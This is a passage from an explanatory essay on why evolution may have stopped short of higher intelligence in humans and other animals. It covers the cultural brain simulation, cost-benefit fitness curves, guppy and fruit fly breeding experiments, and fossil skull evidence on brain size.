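Lineweaver also argues that cases of convergence are less independent than they look. Animals that evolved eyes separately did so over roughly the last 500 million years, after sharing ancestors for about 3.5 billion. They had inherited the same light-sensitive proteins and much of the same genetic machinery. Similarly, dolphins and humans both inherited a head, a small brain and the genes that control brain growth.

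This is a strong objection to using dolphins as evidence about life on other planets, which was Lineweaver's subject. It matters much less for why no other species on Earth matches humans, because all vertebrates inherited the basic parts of a brain and whatever advantage those parts gave. The elephant comparison is also consistent with the chance explanation, since the elephant having the longest nose does not show that a longer one is impossible.

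Whether many lineages had a fair chance of evolving high intelligence depends on how many routes lead to it. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued that there could be many routes, each unlikely, which together made high intelligence likely to evolve. The biologist Ernst Mayr replied that it had evolved in only one small group among thousands of vertebrate groups. Both could be right if lineages can easily become fairly clever but usually stop short of the human level.

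### Hands, long lives and fire

Lineweaver notes that dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years without building a radio telescope, and suggests that they can't because they live underwater and have no hands. Commenters on Armstrong's post proposed other obstacles. Octopuses die after breeding, so they can't teach their young, and they mostly live alone. Underwater animals also can't use fire, which people needed to smelt metal.

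| Animal | Last common ancestor with humans (million years ago) | Handling objects | Lifespan | Learning from others | Access to fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octopus | about 600 | Eight arms | Usually 1–2 years | Little | No |
| Crow | about 310 | Beak and feet | Often over 10 years | Yes | Possible |
| Dolphin | about 85 | No hands | Decades | Yes | No |
| Chimpanzee | about 6 | Hands | Decades | Yes | Possible |

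The octopus's short life doesn't seem physically necessary. In 1977 the psychologist Jerome Wodinsky removed a pair of glands from female octopuses that had laid eggs. The octopuses stopped caring for their eggs, began eating again and lived much longer. Octopuses presumably evolved to die young because living longer after breeding would have added few surviving offspring.

Some commenters doubted that dolphins' bodies would always prevent them from developing technology. One suggested that human engineers in dolphin bodies could eventually do it, perhaps by working from rafts and farming trees on the shore. Others replied that a dolphin could not fell a tree to build the raft. But this argument is about technology, and a dolphin could in principle be more intelligent than any human without using tools.

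A lack of hands would hold back intelligence only if tools are a large part of what makes intelligence useful. Tools may be less useful at sea. Another commenter pointed out that animals on land find plenty of sticks and sharp stones, and that stones don't work well when thrown or dropped underwater. Animals also seem to use tools and build structures mostly on land. If tools are less useful at sea, a slightly cleverer dolphin would gain less than a slightly cleverer ape.

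Chimpanzees are harder to explain, because they have hands, long lives and companions to learn from, and they live on land, where fire is possible. They have also had as much time as humans since the two lineages split. If bad luck stopped them, it must have been something other than the lack of these advantages.

### The start-up problem for culture

Chimpanzees may have been stuck at the beginning of culture. A large brain uses a lot of energy, and one that is good at learning from others is worth that energy only if others know something useful. But knowledge builds up over generations only among animals that are already good at learning it. A young animal with a larger brain than its parents would need more energy, but its parents wouldn't know enough for it to use the extra capacity by copying them.

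In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) simulated how a species might overcome this problem. They assumed that larger brains put a greater burden on an animal but can hold more knowledge, and that knowledge helps animals survive or have more offspring. In their model, brain "size" also stands for complexity.

The simulation starts with 50 groups of 10 individuals. All have small brains, no knowledge and no tendency to learn from others. Four traits are inherited with occasional mutations: brain size, the chance of learning from others instead of alone, the chance of learning from adults other than the parent, and skill at choosing a knowledgeable adult to copy. Individuals learn in two stages, and the second stage represents a longer childhood. One in ten then moves to another group. The chance of dying before reproducing is:

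chance of death = (*b*² ÷ 10,000) × *e*^(−λ*a*/*b*)

Here *b* is brain size, *a* is knowledge, which can't exceed *b*, and λ is how much knowledge helps survival. An individual with a brain of size 50 and no knowledge has a 25 percent chance of dying. If the same brain holds as much knowledge as it can and λ is 2, the chance is about 3.4 percent.

Individuals who learn alone gain knowledge in proportion to their brain size, with some random variation. Those who copy another individual get, on average, a fixed fraction of what that individual knows. If that fraction is 90 percent and nobody adds anything, about 35 percent of the knowledge is left after ten rounds of copying. Knowledge grows only if copying is accurate and some learners improve by chance on what they copied, so that others can copy the improvements.

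The researchers tried copying accuracies from 75 to 100 percent and values of λ from 0 to 2. They also varied how well individuals learned alone and how strongly knowledge affected their share of the offspring. They ran each combination five times, for 200,000 generations each time. At 25 to 30 years per generation, that is 5 to 6 million years, about as long as humans and chimpanzees have been evolving separately.

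In most cases, individuals continued to learn mainly by themselves. But under a narrow range of conditions, larger brains and growing knowledge reinforced each other. The average individual ended up with so much knowledge that it would have had less than a 0.1 percent chance of discovering that much alone.

For this to happen, copying had to be almost perfect. Knowledge also had to be useful enough in the environment to support a large brain. Ancestors had to be good at learning alone, because somebody has to discover what others will copy, but not so good that copying became pointless. Finally, knowledgeable individuals had to have more offspring than others, but only slightly more. When a few of them produced most of the next generation, populations evolved larger brains for learning alone, lost much of their variation in social learning, and often died out.

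Social learning may have spread more easily in reality than in the model by Muthukrishna and colleagues, who deliberately put it at a disadvantage by letting individuals inclined to copy miss the second stage of learning. When they instead started with a population in which everyone copied, individual learners soon took over because there was nothing worth copying. Once enough knowledge had built up, social learning could spread again, and an accuracy of about 85 percent was often enough. Real apes probably started somewhere between that disadvantage and universal copying.

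We also can't infer the chance of a take-off in nature from the share of simulations that produced one, because nobody knows how often real animals meet these conditions. The researchers did compare their results with real species. Brain size correlated with group size at 0.72 among simulated species that relied on social learning, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 in primates. This is only a loose check, because other theories of brain size also predict a positive correlation. The simulation is mainly useful for showing how a modest difference between two similar apes, such as how accurately their young copy adults, could lead to a very large one later.

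Language may involve a similar problem. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) argues that evolution faced two especially hard transitions, to the genetic code and to symbolic language. In both cases, a code and its interpreter are useless without each other. A new word, for example, helps nobody until somebody else understands it. The paper uses game theory to argue that a population may be able to reach a shared code only along a narrow path, and that small departures from this path tend to grow. On this account, bees and dolphins communicate in sophisticated ways but have no lasting store of symbols outside their brains and no way to keep combining symbols into more complex ones.

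Prokopenko and colleagues present this as a conjecture and don't estimate how improbable the transition to language is. The transition would be much easier if language evolved gradually, because even a few shared words can be useful. Researchers still disagree about whether it did.

### Many lineages, one outlier

If chance is the explanation, we would expect clever animals to be scattered across the tree of life, stopped at different levels by different obstacles, with perhaps one lineage far ahead. Living animals fit this pattern well. So does the history of our own lineage, which could easily have looked as if it had stopped too. *Homo erectus* had a brain about three quarters the size of ours, but *The Evolution of Intelligence* reports that the stone handaxe of that time hardly changed in design for more than a million years.

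If several lineages had reached a hard limit shared by all brains, we would expect to find a group of species with similar abilities just below it. Humans have no close rival, so whatever stopped crows and dolphins was probably not such a limit.

Chance explains less well why humans themselves have not become more intelligent. Random genetic change may have shaped parts of the skull in *Homo*, and a further increase in intelligence might depend on a rare mutation that has not yet occurred. But by the time people began to farm, they already had hands, long lives, fire, language and plenty of knowledge worth learning. If their intelligence had stopped rising by then, the obstacles that held back other animals can't explain why.

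## Costs that can make selection stop short

If human intelligence stopped rising before people began to farm, the simplest explanation is that being smarter had begun to mean having fewer surviving children. A larger brain needs more food, takes longer to grow and can make birth more dangerous.

### Where selection stops

Suppose the first improvements in intelligence help an animal a lot and later ones help less, while the cost rises steadily. We can measure both in surviving offspring. If *x* is intelligence on an invented scale, a simple version is:

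surviving offspring = 0.4√*x* − 0.02*x*

The first term is the benefit and the second is the cost.

| Intelligence | Benefit | Cost | Surviving offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3.20 | 1.28 | 1.92 |
| 81 | 3.60 | 1.62 | 1.98 |
| 100 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 121 | 4.40 | 2.42 | 1.98 |
| 144 | 4.80 | 2.88 | 1.92 |

Raising intelligence from 81 to 100 adds 0.4 offspring and removes 0.38, so selection favours it. Raising it from 100 to 121 adds another 0.4 but removes 0.42. Fitness peaks at 100, where the marginal benefit (the gain from slightly more intelligence) equals the marginal cost. An animal at 144 is possible and would solve problems that the others can't, but it would leave fewer descendants than one at 100. Stabilising selection, which holds a trait near its present value, would therefore keep the population close to 100.

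The optimum moves when conditions change. If food became easier to find and the cost of each unit fell by a tenth, it would rise to about 123. The curve is nearly flat at the top, so animals at 81 and 121 have only 1 percent fewer offspring than animals at 100. That difference is far too small to detect in a study of a few dozen animals, but large enough to matter over hundreds of generations.

The benefit of greater intelligence might not level off if individuals mainly compete with each other, because being smarter than your neighbours could remain just as useful however smart everyone becomes. Selection would still stop, but only once the costs had risen enough to cancel the benefit.

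### What a larger brain costs

The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses 20 percent of its resting energy. An adult at rest uses roughly 80 watts, so the brain uses about 16 watts, or 330 kilocalories a day. If energy use rises in proportion to size, a brain 10 percent larger would need another 33 kilocalories a day, about the energy in a third of a banana.

Even that small amount could stop evolution, because an animal can't reduce its brain's energy use when food is scarce. Van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*, point out that a starving body keeps supplying the brain at the expense of other organs, and that interrupting this supply usually does lasting harm. The brain size a species can sustain may therefore depend more on its worst season than on its average one.

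The brain's energy needs are highest in childhood. The anthropologist Christopher Kuzawa and his colleagues estimated in 2014 that the brain of a five-year-old uses about two thirds of the body's resting energy, and that children grow slowly at the age when their brains need the most. A young brain also needs years of practice before it helps much in finding food. Van Schaik and colleagues call this a bootstrapping problem, because a young animal would need the skills of an adult to feed the brain that will give it those skills. Parents can solve this problem by providing food.

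Birds fit this account well. Ducklings and other chicks that feed themselves soon after hatching grow up to have smaller brains for their size than birds whose parents feed them in the nest. Fish and reptiles mostly leave their young to fend for themselves, and their brains are about a tenth the size of those of birds and mammals of similar body size. But fish and reptiles are also cold-blooded and use much less energy overall, so parental care probably explains only part of the difference.

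The mother's pelvis also limits brain size at birth, because a human baby's head only just fits through it. The usual explanation for why the pelvis isn't wider is that this would make walking less efficient, but some researchers doubt this because women with wider hips don't seem to use more energy when they walk. A newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult size. A larger adult brain can still evolve if more of the growth happens after birth, although the child then depends on its parents for longer.

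Mammals with larger brains tend to have longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters, so they usually have fewer offspring. Humans are a partial exception. Chimpanzee mothers give birth about every five or six years, but mothers in hunter-gatherer societies do so about every three or four, even though their children have much larger brains and take longer to grow up. Fathers, grandmothers and older children help to feed the young, so the mother doesn't have to provide all the food herself. Cooperation may therefore have raised the level of intelligence that maximized fitness in humans.

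### Did a smaller gut pay for the brain?

In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive tissue hypothesis to explain how humans get enough energy for their large brains. Human resting energy use seemed to be about normal for a mammal of our size, so they reasoned that some other organ must be using less. The gut also uses a lot of energy, and the human gut is smaller than expected for a primate of our weight. By their calculation, the energy saved by the smaller gut almost exactly matched the extra energy used by the larger brain. A smaller gut would have been enough for a diet of meat and other easily digested foods, and a better brain would have helped people find such foods.

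The largest test of the hypothesis did not support it. In 2011 Ana Navarrete, Carel van Schaik and Karin Isler compared the brains and internal organs of 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. After allowing for body size, they found that species with larger brains did not have smaller guts. Those species did tend to have less body fat. Other studies have found that mammals with larger brains also use more energy at rest, which suggests that many of them eat more to fuel their brains.

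Humans may also fuel a larger brain by using more energy overall. Herman Pontzer and his colleagues reported in 2016 that people used about 400 kilocalories a day more in total than chimpanzees, after adjusting for body size. That is more than the whole human brain uses at rest, so the extra energy could have fuelled a larger brain without reducing the energy used by the gut.

A trade-off between brain and gut size does seem to exist in frogs and several kinds of fish. The evidence suggests that an animal must get the energy for a larger brain somehow, but that different lineages have found different ways to do it. The failure of the expensive tissue hypothesis in mammals therefore doesn't show that brains need little energy, but it does make it less likely that gut size firmly limits brain size.

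### Guppies bred for larger brains

Comparisons between species can't establish cause, but breeding experiments can come closer. Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues in Sweden bred guppies for larger or smaller brains relative to their bodies. They could not weigh the brain of a living fish, so they let 75 pairs in each of three populations breed before dissecting the parents. In each population, they started one line from the offspring of the 20% of pairs with the largest brains and another from the offspring of the 20% with the smallest.

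Brain size changed quickly. After two generations the lines differed by 9 percent, and by the fifth they differed by 15.4 percent in brain size and 11.9 percent in number of neurons.

The large-brained fish seemed to learn better on at least some tasks. In one test, females had to learn which card marked the side of the tank with food, the one with two symbols or the one with four, and the large-brained females did better. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe objected that the small-brained females might not have fed during training, or that the large-brained ones might have preferred one number of symbols. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, replied that the fish had no other food, so they must all have eaten during training. Untrained fish from the large-brained and small-brained lines also did not differ significantly in preference.

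Food did not motivate males as much, so the next test rewarded them with a female at the end of a maze. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, put 36 males through the maze once a day for two weeks. The two groups did not differ significantly on the first day, but over the last three days the large-brained males took 47 seconds on average and the small-brained males took 86. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, which describes a later experiment with 96 females in which the rewarded choice kept switching, reports no difference in how large-brained and small-brained fish learned.

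The large-brained fish also had smaller guts, by 8 percent in females and 20 percent in males, and produced fewer offspring. Kotrschal, Corral‐Lopez and colleagues (2015) reported in *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* that the fish did not make up for their smaller guts by eating more or digesting food better. Large-brained females grew more slowly in their first ten weeks but eventually reached the same size as the others.

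The large-brained fish also had weaker innate immunity, the body's fast first defence. Kotrschal, Kolm and Penn (2016), in *Selection for brain size impairs innate, but not adaptive immune responses*, tested this by transplanting scales between fish and scoring how strongly each rejected the foreign tissue. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019), in *Large brains, short life*, kept 60 guppies, each alone in a tank with plenty of food, until they died. The large-brained fish lived an average of 1,044 days, and the small-brained fish 1,274.

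In a safe tank, fish experience the drawbacks of a larger brain but have few chances to benefit from it. For *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (2015), Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues therefore built six artificial streams and put 800 guppies in each, half with large brains and half with small ones. After six weeks they added a pike cichlid, a fish that hunts guppies in the wild. Thirteen weeks later, 50.2 percent of the large-brained females were still alive, compared with 43.6 percent of the small-brained females. There was no clear difference among males, with 38.3 percent of the large-brained and 40.0 percent of the small-brained still alive. Large-brained males are more colourful, so predators may have noticed them more easily.

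Together, these results closely resemble the curve. In a stream full of predators, few guppies die of old age, so a larger-brained female loses little by ageing faster and gains a lot by escaping more often. In a safe stream with little food, a smaller brain might be better. But the researchers did not measure lifetime offspring in either kind of stream, so we don't know the optimal brain size.

The costs might also shrink with time. A few generations of intense breeding favour any gene variant that enlarges the brain, whatever else it does. Over thousands of generations, other mutations could reduce the side effects. Aiello said in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that she was wary of applying the result to other species and would like to see similar research in mammals such as mice.

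### Learning without a larger brain

A Polish team has since done a related experiment with mice bred for high or low energy use at rest instead of for brain size. The mice with high energy use had larger livers, hearts, kidneys and guts than the others, but their brains were not significantly larger. Goncerzewicz, Górkiewicz and colleagues (2022), in *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities*, tested the mice in cages with drinking bottles in four corners. The mice bred for high energy use learned more quickly which bottle held sugar water, and in a separate test they were quicker to avoid one that contained bitter quinine.

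The team also found a possible reason. In slices of hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, repeated stimulation strengthened the connections between neurons more when the slices came from mice with high energy use. Learning had improved without a larger brain or a smaller gut. The mice still had to eat more, but the laboratory provided the food, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have done well in a winter when food was scarce. The experiment also used only one line of each kind, which makes it harder to rule out accidental genetic differences, but Goncerzewicz and colleagues calculated that chance was unlikely to have produced such a large difference in how much the connections strengthened.

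Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies directly for their ability to learn. They offered flies two fruit jellies to lay eggs on, one made bitter with quinine. Later they offered both jellies without quinine and bred from the eggs laid on the jelly that had not been bitter, so flies that remembered which jelly had been bitter had more descendants. Within about 20 generations, the flies had become much better at learning.

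Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, found that when fruit flies were bred for better learning, their larvae became worse at competing for food. This happened in several separately bred populations, so it is unlikely to have been an accident. The larvae were at a disadvantage before they had any chance to use their better learning as adults.

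Flies bred for learning also died younger. In *Learning Ability and Longevity*, Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008) found that young flies from populations bred for long life learned almost 40 percent less well than normal. Finding the trade-off in both directions is better evidence than either result alone. The team found no effect of breeding for learning on how many eggs survived to adulthood, how fast the flies developed or how well they withstood drying out. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) reports that flies whose ancestors had adapted to a poor diet were also worse at learning.

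Better learning does not always have such large drawbacks. *What are the costs of learning?* describes a parasitic wasp that researchers had bred to learn quickly. These wasps lived as long as ordinary ones, laid as many eggs and stored as much fat. The only sign of a drawback was that the wasps gradually lost their advantage once the researchers stopped selecting for it. If the drawbacks are so small, why don't wild wasps already learn faster? Perhaps learning after a single experience often misleads them, so the drawback would be the mistakes they make rather than harm to their bodies.

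### Do smarter animals leave more offspring?

To find out whether the benefits of greater mental ability outweigh its costs outside breeding experiments, researchers test animals' learning, memory or self-control and then record how long they live or how many young they raise. Madden, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?*, reviewed 45 such studies of 26 species. The studies covered 211 relationships, mostly in birds, between a mental ability and a measure of survival or reproduction.

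| Result | Relationships | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No significant relationship | 149 | 71% |
| Better performers did better | 48 | 23% |
| Better performers did worse | 14 | 7% |

If mental ability made no difference, we would still expect about 5 percent of the 211 tests, or ten or eleven, to come out significant by chance, split about evenly between positive and negative results. The 48 positive results are far more than that, so it looks as if smarter animals often do better.

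But the published results probably exaggerate this. Journals have tended to reject studies that find no effect. Larger studies were less likely to report a significant relationship, although they should be better at detecting a real one. More than two thirds of the significant relationships held only in some cases, such as in one sex or in animals in good condition. None of the researchers had registered their plans in advance, so we can't tell whether they expected these restrictions or found them by searching their data.

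Young pheasants that were slow to give up a learned association after it stopped being correct survived longer in the wild, according to *The quick are the dead*. Changing your mind quickly could be a mistake, even though it sounds intelligent, if conditions usually go back to the way they were.

After adjusting for other differences between the tests, Madden and colleagues estimated that a test involving survival had a 43 percent chance of finding a significant relationship, compared with 9 percent for one involving reproduction. They suspect the measures of reproduction were too crude. Many of the animals breed for several years, but the best measure any study used was the number of young raised in one season.

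We would expect this pattern if most species were near a fitness optimum, where small differences in intelligence hardly affect the number of offspring, but also if the tests measured intelligence badly or the studies were too small. The review therefore can't show that selection has stopped, though it does count against the idea that more intelligence is always a large advantage. Determining whether selection had stopped in humans requires separate evidence from fossils and DNA.

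### Gains in one ability at the expense of another

Intelligence could also have drawbacks within the mind. In 2011 the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig asked why evolution has not already improved memory and attention if drugs or simple genetic changes can do so. They argued that more of a mental ability is often worse, and described trade-offs both within a single task and between different abilities.

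Attention is a good example of the first kind, because an animal can give up on something too early or too late. Imagine a monkey eating fruit in a forest where the trees are five minutes apart. It picks the easy fruit first, so that after *t* minutes it has eaten a share of the tree's fruit equal to 1 − *e*^(−0.6*t*). Its rate of eating, including the walk to the next tree, is:

trees' worth of fruit per minute = (1 − *e*^(−0.6*t*)) ÷ (*t* + 5)

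The monkey gets about 4.5 trees' worth of fruit an hour if it leaves each tree after one minute, 6.3 if it stays for three minutes, and only 4.0 if it stays for ten. A graph of success against persistence is therefore an upside-down U. A drug that made the monkey concentrate for longer would help it if it usually left after one minute, but harm it if it usually left after three.

Hills and Hertwig found the same pattern in people who took stimulants. In one study, modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, improved performance only among participants with lower IQs. In another, amphetamine helped people who had been doing badly on a test of finding links between words, but slightly impaired those who had been doing well.

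The second kind of trade-off is a side effect. High doses of caffeine can keep people alert but also make them anxious and their hands unsteady. People who score highly on tests of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, are more likely to miss their own name in a conversation they are ignoring. Solomon Shereshevskii, a Russian whose memory seemed to have no limit, complained that he could hardly recognise faces because he noticed how they changed with every expression.

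Hills and Hertwig argued that if evolution has already balanced two abilities, improving one should harm the other by more than it helps. They accepted that a mind better in every ability was possible, but thought evolutionary theory made it extremely unlikely.

Their examples are better evidence about attention and memory than about intelligence as a whole. The best level of persistence depends on the tree, and a smarter monkey would judge it better, staying longer in a rich tree and leaving a poor one sooner. The upside-down U shows that too much concentration is harmful, but it doesn't show that an animal can be too good at deciding how much to concentrate. Shereshevskii was only one person, and his memory was so unusual that it may be weak evidence about ordinary improvements.

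Drugs are also a crude test because they change the chemistry of a finished brain, often in many regions at once, whereas evolution can adjust thousands of genes and the way a brain grows. Changing one part of a well-tuned system usually makes it work worse, so a drug's failure to improve the brain doesn't show that a better brain is impossible.

Evidence from single genes is similarly limited. In 1999 researchers genetically changed mice to increase the activity of a receptor involved in memory, and the mice did better on several tests of learning. Another team later found that these mice were more sensitive to lasting pain from inflammation, which could explain why natural selection had not already made the change. But this was only one change in one gene, and other changes might offset the added sensitivity to pain.

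Tests of people also seem to be evidence against trade-offs between mental abilities, though they don't rule them out. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, from vocabulary to puzzles with shapes. If improving one ability usually harmed the rest, we might expect the opposite. But people may differ so much in health, upbringing and harmful mutations that those differences hide a trade-off within each brain. Similarly, rich people tend to have both larger houses and more expensive cars, even though anyone who spends more on a house has less left for a car.

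Hills and Hertwig therefore give good reason to expect side effects from any quick improvement to a brain, but much less reason to think that evolution could not raise many abilities together, especially if food became more plentiful or intelligence more useful.

### When intelligence endangers a whole species

All the costs described so far fall on individuals or their children. Intelligence could also harm a species as a whole, even if it helps each member. Klotz (2026) makes this argument in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* as part of a warning about building artificial general intelligence.

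He first measures success by how long a form of life lasts. Horseshoe crabs, which have very simple brains, have existed for about 450 million years, some 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. Intelligence doesn't seem to have helped in mass extinctions either. The animals that survived the asteroid impact 66 million years ago tended to have small bodies, varied diets and places to shelter, and researchers haven't identified intelligence as a factor.

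Klotz also argues that general intelligence is the only biological strategy that threatens the species that has it. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop farming, but only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. He thinks the same abilities produce both the benefits and the dangers of intelligence, so any species intelligent enough to gain the benefits will soon face the dangers.

If he is right, there might be no species smarter than humans because such species soon destroy themselves. Unlike the costs in the cost curve, this danger could not stop intelligence from rising within a species, because a gene variant that helps its carriers have more children will spread even if it makes extinction more likely a thousand generations later. The danger could only remove a species that had already become intelligent. This explanation therefore requires earlier species at least as intelligent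 as humans, and nobody has found evidence of one.

The comparison with horseshoe crabs is also unfair because they are a group of species, and no single one has lasted for anything like 450 million years. A typical mammal species lasts for about a million years, so *Homo sapiens* is young but has not failed. Mammals as a group have existed for more than 200 million years and include many of the most intelligent animals.

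The evidence about brain size and extinction is mixed. Klotz cites a 2016 study that found that mammals with larger brains had a higher risk of extinction because they breed slowly. But van Schaik and colleagues cite studies of primates and birds in which species with larger brains had more stable populations, which should make them less likely to die out locally. Mass extinctions provide little evidence about high intelligence, because no animal at the time could have foreseen the disaster or stored food for it. Klotz accepts this objection but replies that nobody has seen a more intelligent species survive such a disaster.

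Intelligence may not be the only trait that can endanger the species that have it. Cyanobacteria, which Klotz lists among the great successes, filled the air with oxygen that was poisonous to much of the life around them. They may also have set off an ice age that froze most of their own habitat. They survived, but they could have died out.

The argument's biggest weakness is that it depends on a single species. Klotz himself says that 300,000 years is far too short to judge whether general intelligence is a good long-term strategy. Nuclear weapons are a serious danger, but we can't work out how long intelligent species usually last from one that hasn't died out.

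## What fossil skulls and ancient DNA show about selection in humans

The timing explanation predicts that selection was still raising intelligence when people began to farm, whereas a fitness optimum or a limit on brains could have stopped the rise earlier. Researchers can check this with fossil skulls and ancient DNA, although a skull preserves only the size and rough shape of a brain.

Directional selection would produce a trend that keeps going the same way, and stabilising selection would produce a plateau. If conditions changed so that slightly less intelligent people had more surviving children, the trend would reverse. The average can also change randomly without selection, through genetic drift, because some people happen to have more children than others. A limit on brains could explain a plateau but not a reversal, while a fitness optimum could explain either because it moves when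 conditions change.

### Six models of a changing skull

Many researchers have assumed that steady selection for intelligence enlarged the human braincase. Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, tested this on 63 fossil skulls and 24 recent ones. They recorded the positions of 21 points on the braincase and 23 on the face, then grouped the skulls by species and age. The groups formed two sequences starting with early *Homo*, one of six groups ending with living people and one of five ending with the late Neanderthals.

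They compared six models of how the groups could have come to differ. In the directional model, the trait changes by a random amount at each step, but the average change is above or below zero, so the trait tends to move one way. In the random model, the average change is zero, so the trait wanders. In the stasis model, the groups scatter around one fixed optimum, while in strict stasis any differences between them are just sampling error. In the other two, more complicated models, the trait either moves towards an optimum from wherever it started or jumps suddenly from one plateau to another.

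Akaike weights divide a total of 1 among the models according to how well each fits the data, with a penalty for every extra quantity a model has to estimate. The two complicated models scored zero on every measure, and the others scored as follows for the braincase:

| Lineage and feature | Directional | Random | Stasis | Strict stasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, height and breadth | 0.036 | 0.961 | 0.003 | 0 |
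| *Homo sapiens*, overall size | 0.001 | 0.163 | 0.835 | 0 |
| Neanderthal, height and breadth | 0.024 | 0.931 | 0.045 | 0 |
| Neanderthal, overall size | 0 | 0.064 | 0.053 | 0.883 |

Gradual directional selection scored no higher than 0.041 for any feature of the braincase or face. Hubbe and Harvati concluded that it played a limited role and that stabilising selection and constraints mattered more. They suggest that brains grew when something relaxed those constraints, such as eating more meat or learning to cook.

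This is weaker evidence against directional selection than the weights suggest. The random model is the directional model with the average change fixed at zero, so the directional model can never fit the data worse. It scored lower only because it was penalized for having one more quantity to estimate, and that penalty is large when there are only six groups to fit. Hubbe and Harvati acknowledge that on fit alone, directional selection would do better for the features most closely tied to brain expansion. They also say they may have had too few groups to test the two complicated models properly. When they left out early *Homo*, a group of only two skulls, those two models fitted the Neanderthal lineage best.

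"Stasis" is also a misleading name for how braincase size changed in our lineage. It grew from early *Homo* to *Homo heidelbergensis*, a probable ancestor of both *Homo sapiens* and the Neanderthals, and later shrank somewhat. With so few groups, a rise followed by a fall can look like scatter around a fixed average. A good fit to the random model does not rule out selection either, because selection that often changes direction leaves much the same pattern.

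Studies with more points in time have found clearer trends. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combined 14 earlier studies and grouped the skulls into periods of 100,000 years. Brain volume hardly changed from 3.2 to 2 million years ago, rose until 1.5 million years ago, stayed level until 700,000 years ago, and then rose again until about 10,000 years ago.

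In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analysed 285 skulls of humans and their extinct relatives. Because the family tree, dates and body weights are uncertain, they repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different plausible values. Brains grew relative to bodies within species, rather than in jumps between species, and this growth was faster in later species. The team thinks the strength of selection for larger brains varied from species to species.

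Drift alone also seems unlikely to explain larger brains, because *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* reports that brains grew separately in at least three lineages of *Homo*. If brain size in each lineage were equally likely to drift up or down, it would go up in all three only one time in eight. *Accelerated evolution increased craniofacial divergence between humans and great apes* reports that human skulls have changed about twice as much as expected from drift at a constant rate. Brains probably grew in bursts, under selection that was sometimes strong and sometimes absent.

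### Why a plateau is ambiguous

Brain volume may have levelled off long before farming. *Human brains have shrunk* (2023), by the anthropologist Jeremy DeSilva's team, reports an average of 1,458 cubic centimetres for 136 *Homo sapiens* skulls from between 300,000 and 11,700 years ago, with no trend over that period. Püschel and colleagues found an increase within *Homo sapiens*, however, so the plateau isn't certain.

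At a fitness optimum, people would carry gene variants that could enlarge the brain further, but those variants would leave them with fewer children. At a limit, no such variants would exist, or they would damage the brain too badly to be useful. Average brain size stays the same in both cases, so the skulls look identical. To tell the two apart, we would have to change the conditions and see whether the brain responds, which nobody can do with people. Guppy brains did respond in the Swedish breeding experiments, so guppies were not at a limit.

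The skull volumes had an average of 1,458 cubic centimetres and a standard deviation of 140, so about one person in six would have had a brain larger than 1,600. The average therefore can't be the largest volume that a human body can support. It could still be the volume beyond which extra tissue no longer improves thinking, but we can't determine that from skulls.

Neanderthal brains levelled off at almost the same size as ours, averaging 1,459 cubic centimetres in 14 skulls. A shared limit could explain this, but so could selection for a similar brain size. The two species had similar bodies, gave birth in similar ways and had to find food for slow-growing children, so the best brain size for survival and reproduction was probably similar too.

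### Two species with small brains

Brains did not get bigger in every branch of the human family. *Homo naledi*, found in a South African cave in 2013, lived at about the same time as the earliest *Homo sapiens*. *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* (Cofran, Hurst and Hawks, 2026) gives dates of 335,000 to 241,000 years ago and brain volumes of 465 to 610 millilitres, well under half the *Homo sapiens* average. *Australopithecus* had brains about as small more than a million years earlier.

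These small brains had some human features. The surface of the brain leaves an impression on the inside of the skull, and in *Homo naledi* this impression shows an enlarged, human-like arrangement in a part of the frontal lobe that living people use for speech and making stone tools. Some researchers, including John Hawks, think *Homo naledi* carried its dead deep into the cave and buried them. Others dispute the burials, which would be the oldest known. If the burials were real, a brain the size of a great ape's was capable of behaviour usually associated with much larger brains.

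*Homo floresiensis*, the metre-tall species from the island of Flores, had an even smaller brain of about 430 cubic centimetres but made stone tools. According to *Unique Dental Morphology of Homo floresiensis and Its Evolutionary Implications*, its teeth suggest that it evolved from early *Homo erectus* on Java. If so, its brain shrank to about half the size of its ancestor's. Large mammals often shrink on islands, where food is limited.

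Other researchers think *Homo floresiensis* came from an ancestor whose brain was already small. *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution* compares the species with other primates whose brains have shrunk. Descent from a typical *Homo erectus* would fit those cases only if *Homo floresiensis* weighed about 16 kilograms. Descent from a smaller-brained ancestor, such as *Homo habilis*, would fit them at any weight from 16 to 24 kilograms. We therefore can't be sure that its brain shrank much.

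Even so, neither species fits the idea that selection always favored larger human brains. A hard limit can't explain their small brains either, since close relatives had brains two or three times as large, made from the same materials. Their brain sizes are easier to explain if the fittest size depends on food and way of life. Both species also show that a lineage can stay far below what is physically possible for a very long time, and an outside observer might conclude the same about *Homo sapiens*.

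### Did brains shrink 3,000 years ago?

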